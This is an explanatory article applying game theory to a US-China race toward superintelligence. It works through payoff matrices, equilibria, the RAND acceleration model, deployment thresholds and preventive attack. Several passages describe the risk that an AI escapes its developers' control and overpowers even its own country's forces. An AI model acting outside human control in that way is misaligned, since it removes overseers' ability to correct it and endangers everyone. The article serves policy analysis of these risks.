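# Race or Halt: The Payoff Matrix for Two Superpowers Developing Advanced AI, and the Risk of Preemptive War

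## The four outcomes when two powers can race or halt

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Strategists applied it to nuclear weapons early in the Cold War, and over the past decade researchers have applied it to the competition between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence. In many of these models, the two countries can compete to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that does not yet exist and would greatly outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers use the models to study whether two governments that understood the dangers would still hurry to build ASI, and whether either would attack the other to prevent it.

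The simplest model has two players with two choices each. A side races if it develops advanced AI as fast as it can, accepting less safety work as a result. It halts if it stops or suspends development of the most advanced systems. These choices produce four possible outcomes, and a payoff matrix is a table showing how much each side values each outcome.

Real politics has more than two players. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) defend the two-player simplification by arguing that very few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. They also concede that a state is not a unified actor. A US administration, for example, has to win an election as well as beat a rival. The two-player model also leaves out the private companies that do much of the development.

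### What each side gains and fears

If both sides halt, neither faces a rival armed with superintelligence or risks losing control of its own. They give up or postpone the advances in medicine, science and productivity that superintelligence might bring. Each also has to worry that the other is continuing development in secret.

If one side races while the other halts, the racer can expect to develop advanced AI first. It hopes to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or disarm the rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the AI would have to produce a very rapid jump in military power, because a gradual one would give the rival time to catch up or interfere. It would also have to undermine the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even if the racer won, it would face two dangers. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts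 outside its developers' control with catastrophic results. The other, which Katzke and Futerman stress, is that the few people in charge of such a system would hold the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

The side that halts alone is in the worst position. It may end up at the mercy of the winner, and halting hasn't made it any safer, since an AI that escapes control in one country threatens the other too.

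If both race, each may win or lose. Both are also under pressure to shift people and computing power from research on controlling AI to making it more capable, so the danger they share is likely to grow.

Writers disagree about how bad these outcomes are relative to one another. Katzke and Futerman describe a "realist" state that puts its own survival above everything and treats subjection to an adversary as a worst case on a par with human extinction. They imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI and a 20% chance that China builds it if the US does not. Such a government would build ASI, because doing so carries the smaller chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues instead set no upper limit on the harm from uncontrolled ASI, so it can outweigh both defeat and anything a state could gain by winning.

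### Best replies and equilibrium

A payoff is a number for how much a side values an outcome. It can reflect anything the side cares about, including what happens to the other side. A best reply is the choice that gives a side its highest payoff against a particular choice by the rival. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to everything the rival might do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

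An equilibrium can exist without a dominant strategy. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops, but would each rather meet at the other's favourite than go to their own alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because if one friend goes there, the other does best to go too. The theory doesn't predict which of the two meetings will happen.

In a game played only once, the order of the payoffs is enough to find the best replies. Oye (1985) makes this point in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a standard treatment of why states cooperate without a world government, and sorts international situations by how states rank the outcomes. Four rankings matter most for the choice between racing and halting.

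| Game | Each side's ranking, best outcome first | Best reply | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both halt, both race, halt alone | Race, whatever the rival does | Both race |
| Stag hunt | Both halt, race alone, both race, halt alone | Do what the rival does | Both halt, or both race |
| Harmony | Both halt, race alone, halt alone, both race | Halt, whatever the rival does | Both halt |
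| Deadlock | Race alone, both race, both halt, halt alone | Race, whatever the rival does | Both race |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure 100 consecutive times in early 1950. Flood and Dresher were working at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to think about military strategy. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that RAND took up game theory because of its possible uses in global nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners to explain the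 idea to an audience of psychologists.

Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not defect every time, although the equilibrium required it. Nash replied that this proved little about a game played once, because in a hundred-round game each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The matrix for AI normally represents a game played once, on the assumption that the first side to reach superintelligence ends the contest.

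In the stag hunt, a group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays in position, and any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Each prefers a share of the stag, so none is tempted to leave unless he suspects that another will. Katzke and Futerman, who call the same game a trust dilemma, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table fits their explanation only if the column player's number is read first.) A government in this game wants to keep to a halt as long as it is confident that its rival will too.

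Harmony is the easy case because each side would halt even if the other raced. In Oye's example from trade, a pure free-trader thinks open markets are best for his own country no matter what others do, so two governments of free-traders need no treaty.

Deadlock looks like the prisoner's dilemma from outside because both sides race in either game, but in a deadlock both sides prefer racing to a mutual halt. Oye gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. He also passes on a warning that analysts who see conflict should check for deadlock before they puzzle over why the parties missed a common interest. So the fact that two countries are racing to develop AI doesn't show that either regrets it. A treaty could help two governments out of a prisoner's dilemma if it changed their payoffs, for instance by penalising cheats, but it wouldn't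 help if both governments would turn down a halt.

Deadlock appears in models of AI races, sometimes as an intermediate stage. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a player 2.4 per round for unsafe development against a safe rival, 2 when both are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Two unsafe players therefore do better each round than two safe ones. But unsafe play also adds to the risk of disaster over the whole race. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, two players who stay safe throughout have the higher total payoff, even though unsafe play still gives a higher payoff in each round.

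Swapping two outcomes in a government's ranking can therefore change the game. Bruns (2018), in a paper on shared resources, traces a path of such swaps from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt and then to a game without conflict. In the table above, a government moves from the first row to the second when it comes to prefer a mutual halt to racing alone. If it also comes to think that a two-sided race is worse than halting alone, it moves to harmony.

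The two sides may rank the outcomes differently, and a temptation to race alone on just one side can be enough to prevent a halt. Suppose Washington has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing those of a stag hunt. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer to match a halt, but if it knows Washington's preferences, it expects no halt and races too. Both end up with an outcome they like less than a mutual halt. When racing is dominant for both, neither needs to know the other's preferences to decide to race.

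### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Each side values the status quo at 0, winning at 10, losing at −10 and loss of control at −40. The chance that the winner's AI escapes control, q, is 0.1. If only one side races, it wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

Most of the outcomes are now gambles, so each payoff is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The size of these values now matters as well as their order.

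- Both halt: the status quo continues, worth 0 to each side.
- Race alone: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 9 − 4 = 5.
- Halt alone: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−40) = −9 − 4 = −13.
- Both race: each side has a 45% chance of a controlled win, a 45% chance of a controlled loss and a 10% chance of loss of control, so 4.5 − 4.5 − 4 = −4.

In the matrix, the US payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China halts | China races |
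|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 0, 0 | −13, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −13 | −4, −4 |

If China halts, the United States gets 0 by halting and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets −13 by halting and −4 by racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy, and because the matrix is symmetrical it is dominant for China too. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both race and each gets −4. Both would prefer the top left cell, where both halt, but from there either could move from 0 to 5 by racing alone. With payoffs in the order 5, 0, −4, −13, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

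When two equal rivals both race, the expected gain from winning cancels the expected loss from losing, so the −4 comes entirely from the danger they share, 0.1 × (−40). Each government races to avoid the −13 it would get by halting alone, and together they take on a risk that neither would face if both halted.

These results depend on the inputs. If q rises above 0.2, racing alone is worth less than the status quo and the game becomes a stag hunt. If the payoff from losing rises to −5 and q falls to 0.01, the game becomes a deadlock. Racing alone is then worth 9.5, mutual racing about 2.1, a mutual halt still 0 and halting alone about −5.4, so both governments would refuse a proposed halt.

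The example also assumes that only the winner's AI can do damage. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and list it among the limits of their model, because a country that has lost the race might still finish a dangerous system.

### What "halt" can mean

So far a mutual halt has been worth exactly 0, the value of the world as it is. That is right only if "halt" means that nobody builds the technology and nobody minds going without it. People who call for a halt have meant different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter in which it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and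 strong public support. Unlike the pause, the prohibition has no fixed end date and might last for decades or forever.

The race resumes after a temporary pause, so the pause's value depends on what the two sides do with the time. Suppose that in the worked example both governments pause, do safety research, and then race with q cut from 0.1 to 0.05. Wins and losses still cancel, so each side gets 0.05 × (−40) = −2. This is better than the −4 from racing without a pause but worse than the 0 from a permanent halt, so racing alone, worth 5, is more tempting than it would be if the halt were permanent. If neither side learns anything during the pause, mutual halting is worth the same −4 as mutual racing, and the payoff just comes later.

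Halting can also mean that both sides keep building, but slowly and with great care. Roussel and colleagues use "pause" this way in their formal model, although their text describes it as a temporary stop. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while a side that pauses and wins carries none. One side still wins even if both pause, so the model has no outcome in which the status quo continues. A safe win is worth 1 and, when the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0. Two evenly matched states that both pause therefore get an expected 0.5 each, because each has an even chance of winning.

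In the worked example, switching from "never build" to "build slowly" makes no difference on average to evenly matched sides, because an even gamble between 10 and −10 is worth 0, but it makes a large difference when one side is ahead. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning and slow development removes the risk of losing control, a slow build is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to the leader and −4 to the trailing side. If they race with the same odds, the leader gets −0.4 and the trailing side −7.6. Both sides therefore prefer a slow build to a race, but the trailing side would much rather have a complete stop, worth 0, while the leader prefers the slow build. Two governments could both declare themselves in favour of a halt and still disagree about whether it means stopping completely or building slowly, which a treaty would have to settle.

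Speed can also be a matter of degree. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose a speed at every moment, from zero to full, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below full speed. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm that paces itself may go some distance beyond safety knowledge when it is in the lead, then waits for either safety knowledge or its rival to catch up.

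Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria in a middle range, and only pacing is an equilibrium when the risk is high. Their model is about firms that maximise profit, although they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, risk comes from existing capabilities, so a firm that stops while its AI is ahead of safety remains in danger until safety catches up. If two governments halted in that position, the outcome would not be worth 0 either, because some q would remain from the systems already running.

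### Attack as a third choice

A two-by-two matrix lets each government choose only to race or halt, so it leaves out the possibility of an attack. The −4 for mutual racing applies only if both governments let the race run to its end, including the one that can see it is losing. To include war, the modeller must add a third choice, to strike, and assign a value to its consequences.

The matrix also leaves out other endings. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes a race in which the participants destroy one another's ability to continue, and one in which several reach superintelligence at about the same time. It also describes how fighting might begin with sabotage of training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) or attacks on chip manufacturing.

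A preemptive strike responds to an enemy attack that seems imminent, while a preventive strike aims to stop a future shift in power, even if the enemy has no plan to attack. A government that bombed a rival's data centres a year before the rival finished its superintelligence would be acting preventively, though writers on AI often call such attacks "preemptive". Katzke and Futerman use that word for attacks on American data centres and chip factories, and explain that they mean attacks made before anyone has developed superintelligence. Their reasoning also shows why prevention is the more relevant idea, because if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a rival that waits until it is about to be used will be too late to stop it.

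In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) made an early attempt to apply nuclear thinking to an AI race. Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy argued that MAD would not be enough to avert catastrophe between states with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not confined to particular tasks. Even if people kept control of AGI, they argued, it would give a belligerent state many more ways to do harm. It might work out how to wreck a rival's economy, or spread code that could seize power grids and communication networks.

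Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a treaty through the United Nations and a single international AGI project, modelled on the International Space Station, to replace the rival programmes. They gave no payoffs and drew no matrix, and their proposal falls outside the four cells because the two powers would neither race nor halt. As an alternative, they suggested a watchdog agency with legal authority to freeze unlawful programmes anywhere in the world. They thought states were less likely to agree to this, because it is perhaps easier to bring people together to build something than to set up a body that forbids it. They doubted that either plan would end the competition, and concluded that an AI arms race "most likely cannot be stopped, only managed".

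## The case that each side should race whatever the other does

People who want their country to race usually argue that racing wins the contest if the rival halts, and that halting loses it if the rival races. For a government that accepts both claims, racing is the dominant strategy.

### Why halting looks like losing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the advantage this would give to that of the US-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which had a lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner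 thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI progress becomes very rapid.

He expects the advantage to extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He also fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, because robotic soldiers and police would never join a coup or a revolt. If he is right, the side that halts alone loses its independence and may never get it back.

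American think tanks make a similar argument against proposed bans. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation replied the same day with *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), which argued that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. This is the reasoning behind the −13 for halting alone in the earlier worked example.

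The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, objected to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition. The news aggregator Ground News lists AEI's article as *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). If each side in the worked example valued a permanent halt at −5 because of the lost progress, both would prefer mutual racing at −4, and the game would be a deadlock.

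Another AEI article, *Stop the AI Pause*, argues that even a temporary limit on AI would create more problems than it solved for democracies facing authoritarian competitors. It cites the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme.

Most of these objections concern a halt by the United States alone. But halting alone is also the worst outcome in a stag hunt, where both sides would keep to a mutual halt. To show that racing is dominant, its supporters must also show that a government would race against a rival that had really stopped. The Soviet case is more useful to them here, because Moscow chose to arm while others kept the treaty, but it is evidence of prisoner's dilemma preferences in only one government and about one weapon.

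Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties applies whether the other side races or halts. He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also understand how much it could lose by being a few months behind. Each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement and would expect the other to be tempted too. He therefore calls a safety treaty "fanciful" and hopes instead that an alliance of democracies will get well ahead and use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

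His version of racing differs from the matrix's because he wants the leader to use part of its lead to improve safety. It might delay for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computing power to safety research. He thinks the leader could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. In the worked example, racing alone was worth 5 when the winner had a 10% chance of losing control. If a long lead let the winner cut that chance to 2%, racing alone would be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 9.

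But only one country can have such a lead. A Chinese strategist who accepted Aschenbrenner's estimate of the prize would advise Beijing to get ahead, and the two countries would end up in the close race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of AI developers cutting safety under competition. Each team draws a random capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

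How much safety the teams give up depends partly on how much they dislike losing to each other, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins. Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. At full enmity, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

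Disaster can become more likely when rivals know more about each other. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster at full enmity rises from one half to two thirds when both teams know both capabilities. The more capable team then bases its safety level on its lead, choosing 0.5 if it is ahead by 0.5 but only 0.1 if it is ahead by 0.1. This supports Aschenbrenner's point about a healthy lead, but it also means a government may take more risks after learning that its rival is close behind.

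### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which each country develops AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk. The model assumes that no country stops and that exactly one will develop AGI, so a "halt" here means continuing at the baseline pace. The report presents the model as a neutral way to compare policies, and it can support either racing or restraint depending on the inputs.

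There are four inputs:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- c is the cost to each country, from misuse, loss of control or war, if at least one of them accelerates.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that accelerates. It is less than one half.

When both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Two countries at the baseline pace therefore expect 0.5A + 0.5B each. If one of them accelerates, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it now pays c, so it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is the better choice if

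(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B,

which simplifies to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the difference in payoff between winning and losing. If this product exceeds the cost of acceleration, a country gains by accelerating against a rival that holds back.

If the rival is already accelerating, matching it gives 0.5A + 0.5B − c, while holding back gives xA + (1 − x)B − c. The cost c is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Matching is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive if winning is worth more than losing and speed improves the odds.

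If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70% against a slow rival or from 30% to 50% against a fast one. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16 in either case.

With c = 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the US payoff first.

| c = 10 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
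| **US: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 66 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If China accelerates, the United States gets 50 by accelerating and 34 by holding back. Accelerating is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate and get 50 each when they could have had 60 each by holding back.

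With c = 30, every cell except the top left falls by another 20.

| c = 30 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| **US: accelerated** | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

If China holds back, the United States now gets 60 by holding back and 46 by racing, so it holds back too. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gives it 30 rather than 14. Racing is therefore no longer a dominant strategy. The game has become a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race.

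Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because both countries bear c in full as soon as either accelerates. Once China has accelerated, American restraint does not reduce c, and it lowers the American chance of winning. In this model, a government that knew the technology was extremely dangerous would still race if it was sure its rival would.

This depends on Abraham and colleagues' definition of c as a fixed cost, which they list among the limits of their model. If a second racer increased the danger, a country whose rival was racing would have a reason to hold back. With the numbers above, it would do so if racing too added more than 16 to the cost. For example, if one racer causes a cost of 30 and two cause 50, matching the rival is worth 10 and holding back is worth 14.

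The countries also lose c when the slower, more careful side wins, although Abraham and colleagues describe that side's AGI as less risky. If they lost c only when an accelerating country won, holding back would be the best reply to a racer once c exceeded about 53. Neither change would sustain the halt at c = 10, where the gain from racing is larger than the danger.

The size of the prize matters as much as the danger. If B rises from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating falls from 16 to 8, which is less than a cost of 10. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, even if neither side grows more afraid of AGI. Abraham and colleagues also consider that the second country might do better than the first by learning from its efforts, which would remove the reason to hurry.

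*Race or Halt* assumes that both countries judge the payoffs and risks in the same way. This matters to anyone who hopes to stop the race by publicising the danger. If Beijing raised its estimate of c to 30 while Washington's stayed at 10, both would still accelerate, as in the earlier case where only Washington was tempted to race alone.

### Repeating the choice

Governments can revise their plans many times before AGI arrives. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players can often cooperate by threatening to punish cheating in later rounds, if they care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, each will cheat in the last round whatever happened earlier. The threat of punishment then can't deter cheating in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

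A race to AGI ends when someone builds it, but nobody knows when that will be. Abraham and colleagues represent this uncertainty with p, the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If it does arrive, the countries receive the payoffs in the matrix and the game ends. If it doesn't, they collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI and choose again. The interim return is C for each country if both hold back and D for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

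A country that never changes its pace can expect p/(1 − p) rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives, which is nine rounds if p is 0.9 and one if p is 0.5. With c = 10, accelerating alone adds 16 − 10 = 6 to the expected payoff from AGI itself. For holding back to make up for this, its interim returns must exceed those from accelerating alone by about 0.67 per round over nine rounds, or by 6 if there is only one round.

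If countries can react to each other, they can use a grim trigger strategy, in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. With c still at 10 and interim returns left out for now, a country that sticks to the agreement expects 60. One that cheats gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round, which has probability 1 − p. Otherwise both countries race from then on, and it expects 50.

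| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Keep the agreement | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 51.6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 62.8 |

When AGI seems far away, a side that cheats will probably suffer the punishment. When AGI seems close, it may win before any punishment begins. The agreement fails once p drops below 0.375, even if the prize, the danger and the payoff from mutual restraint stay the same. Aschenbrenner expects arms control to be least stable around the arrival of superintelligence, and the RAND model offers one reason for this.

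Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed but acknowledge that it might change as the technology advances. If both governments know the date at which p will drop below 0.375 and stay there, the agreement fails from the start, as it does in a game with a known last round. Both will race from that date whatever happened before, so keeping the agreement in the previous round earns no future reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Uncertainty about how close AGI is could therefore help to preserve an agreement.

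Interim returns can strengthen or weaken the case for racing. Abraham and colleagues find that if p is high enough, cooperation can last as long as C is greater than D, that is, as long as two careful countries earn more along the way than two hurried ones. But faster development might also bring better products to sell. Suppose accelerating earns a country 1 more per round than holding back, whatever its rival does. Even with p = 0.9, cheating is then worth 60.6 and keeping the agreement is worth 60. RAND's report doesn't estimate these returns.

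The threat of punishment also works only if each country can find out that the other has accelerated. A government that can cheat unseen for several rounds has several chances to reach AGI before its rival responds.

### Deploying first

In the RAND model, a country decides how fast to build. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) examines the decision to switch on a finished but possibly unsafe system. It starts from real options theory in finance, which treats an investment as something a firm can make now or later. When the outcome is very uncertain, it is often worth waiting to learn more, and even rivals in a winner-take-all patent race may both hold back. This makes it puzzling that the United States and China are speeding up even though people in both countries talk about a possible catastrophe.

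Tan compares a leader, who deploys AGI first, with a follower, who waits while the other side deploys. Suppose the system is worth V, costs I to deploy and has a chance s of being safe. In the extreme winner-take-all case, the payoffs are:

- Leader: s × V − (1 − s) × damage − I
- Follower: −(1 − s) × damage

The follower gets none of the prize but suffers the same damage if the leader's system goes wrong. To find when a side would rather lead than follow, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The damage appears in both and cancels, leaving V = I / s. A side therefore deploys once the system is worth more than I / s, however much damage a failure would do.

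Take s = 0.8, I = 10 and V = 25.

| | Damage of 100 | Damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −10 | −190 |
| Payoff from waiting while the rival deploys | −20 | −200 |
| V above which deploying beats waiting | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| V above which deploying has a positive payoff | 37.5 | 262.5 |

In both columns, deploying first is expected to do more harm than good, but it is still better by 10 than letting the rival deploy first. The "suicide region" is the range of values between the last two rows. It widens as the possible damage grows, because the threshold at which deployment makes sense for its own sake rises while the threshold at which competition triggers it stays the same.

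The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes in plain language the same pressure to launch an unfinished system to stop the rival launching first. It says states race because they see defeat as worse than the risk of catastrophe. Tan's equations don't require that assumption. In them, the follower gets a payoff of 0 if the rival's AI turns out to be safe, which is far better than the catastrophe, but waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

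Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There, s is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and damage is the cost of the retaliation. If neither side strikes, both survive, so waiting is worth about 0. A first strike becomes worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − s) × damage) / s.

The damage from retaliation now affects the threshold. With the same numbers, the threshold is 37.5 when that damage is 100 and 262.5 when it is 1,000. The more destructive the weapons, the more a government must hope to gain before it attacks. If a strike has almost no chance of disarming the enemy, the threshold becomes enormous. Tan concludes that mutually assured destruction can restrain nuclear powers but not the two sides in an AGI race.

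He also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident short of global ruin, would not slow the race by itself. That follows if the accident only persuades governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But the chance that the system is safe, s, still affects the decision, because an unsafe system brings no prize. If an accident persuaded both governments that s was 0.4 instead of 0.8, the threshold for deploying would double from 12.5 to 25.

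Tan's main remedy is to share the prize through a treaty that redistributes the gains afterwards. In his model, if the follower receives 40% of the value of a safe system, the threshold for deploying rises to 62.5 when the damage is 100. If the follower receives half, there is no advantage in being first and the threshold becomes infinite. Two governments would struggle to rely on such a treaty if the winner gained a decisive advantage, since nobody could then make the winner share. Tan also suggests that a developer post a large deposit and lose it if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. The full deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, and he accepts that nobody could post that much.

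### If waiting lowers the risk

The damage cancels only because waiting leaves the total risk unchanged. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system. He doesn't include the option of both sides waiting. This is like looking only at the column of the RAND matrix where China accelerates, in which c also cancels. If China holds back, c can be large enough to stop the United States from racing.

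To test the result, let k be the amount by which one side's waiting reduces the overall chance of catastrophe. The payoff from waiting becomes −(1 − s − k) × damage, and a side deploys only if

V > (I + k × damage) / s.

| What happens if one side waits | k | Threshold, damage of 100 | Threshold, damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys an equally risky system | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The risk falls by half | 0.1 | 25 | 137.5 |
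| Nobody deploys | 0.2 | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| The rival deploys a riskier system | −0.1 | 0 | Deploy at any value |

Tan's result is the first row, and his nuclear standoff corresponds to the third. In the cases between them, where waiting reduces the risk even modestly, the decision again depends on the size of the catastrophe. Waiting could halve the risk if there were only an even chance that the rival would deploy, or if the rival were certain to deploy but used the extra time to make its system safer.

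The last row also comes from Tan, who calls it the "saviour's trap". A side that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's wants to deploy first to prevent a disaster, and the larger the possible disaster, the stronger the motive. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. If two rivals each believe their own system is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

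Whether k is positive depends largely on how close the rival is. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research. With a learning rate of 0.5 a year in his formula, a system that has reached s = 0.80 would reach about 0.88 after one more year. The leader can't use that year if the rival is ready to deploy tomorrow, but it can if reliable monitoring shows that the rival is two years behind. Tan agrees that the leader would then go back to weighing the danger. He warns that the same monitoring could have the opposite effect near the end, because a trailing side that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. It might also attack the leader's programme, an option that his model leaves out.

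A supporter of racing could reply that the model understates how bad defeat is. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but gives it a payoff of 0 when the leader's system is safe, the same as if nobody had deployed. Suppose defeat has a payoff of -50, and the rival is sure to deploy but will use any extra time to raise its own chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.9. Waiting then means a 90% chance of defeat, which subtracts 45 from the formula's numerator. If catastrophe has a payoff of -100, the waiting side should deploy however little its system is worth, even though waiting would halve the risk. If catastrophe has a payoff of -1,000, it should wait unless the system is worth more than about 81. So even when the rival is sure to deploy, a government that considers defeat a twentieth as bad as catastrophe may have reason to wait, though one that considers it half as bad has reason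 to go first.

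## The case that a mutual halt can be stable

In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a higher cost of acceleration turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Several writers think the real contest is already a stag hunt because superintelligence is so dangerous. They accept that a government does badly if it halts while its rival races, but they argue that even a purely selfish government would halt if its rival really did, because the danger of racing alone would outweigh the prize.

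### The trust dilemma

In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman used their opponents' assumptions to argue that a mutual halt can be stable. Anyone who wants the United States to race has to believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs and examine what else they imply.

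Loss of control becomes a graver threat, because a system able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It also becomes more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability. Such a jump might happen if AI systems took over AI research and each generation helped to build the next. Control methods that worked on one generation might fail on a much more capable one, and engineers would have little time to find replacements.

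Katzke and Futerman show that someone who expects an enormous prize should also expect a higher risk of losing control, but they take no position on how likely that loss is. A person who thinks AI is easy to control however fast it is developed could accept their whole argument and still want to race.

Winning the race could also threaten the winner's own political system, because the few people in charge of the AI could turn it on their own country. A race would have to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for public oversight. Beating China to protect democracy could therefore end democracy in the United States. Katzke and Futerman add the danger of war with a rival that expects to be disarmed. A country that races would have to avoid that war, then keep control of its AI, then preserve its own constitution.

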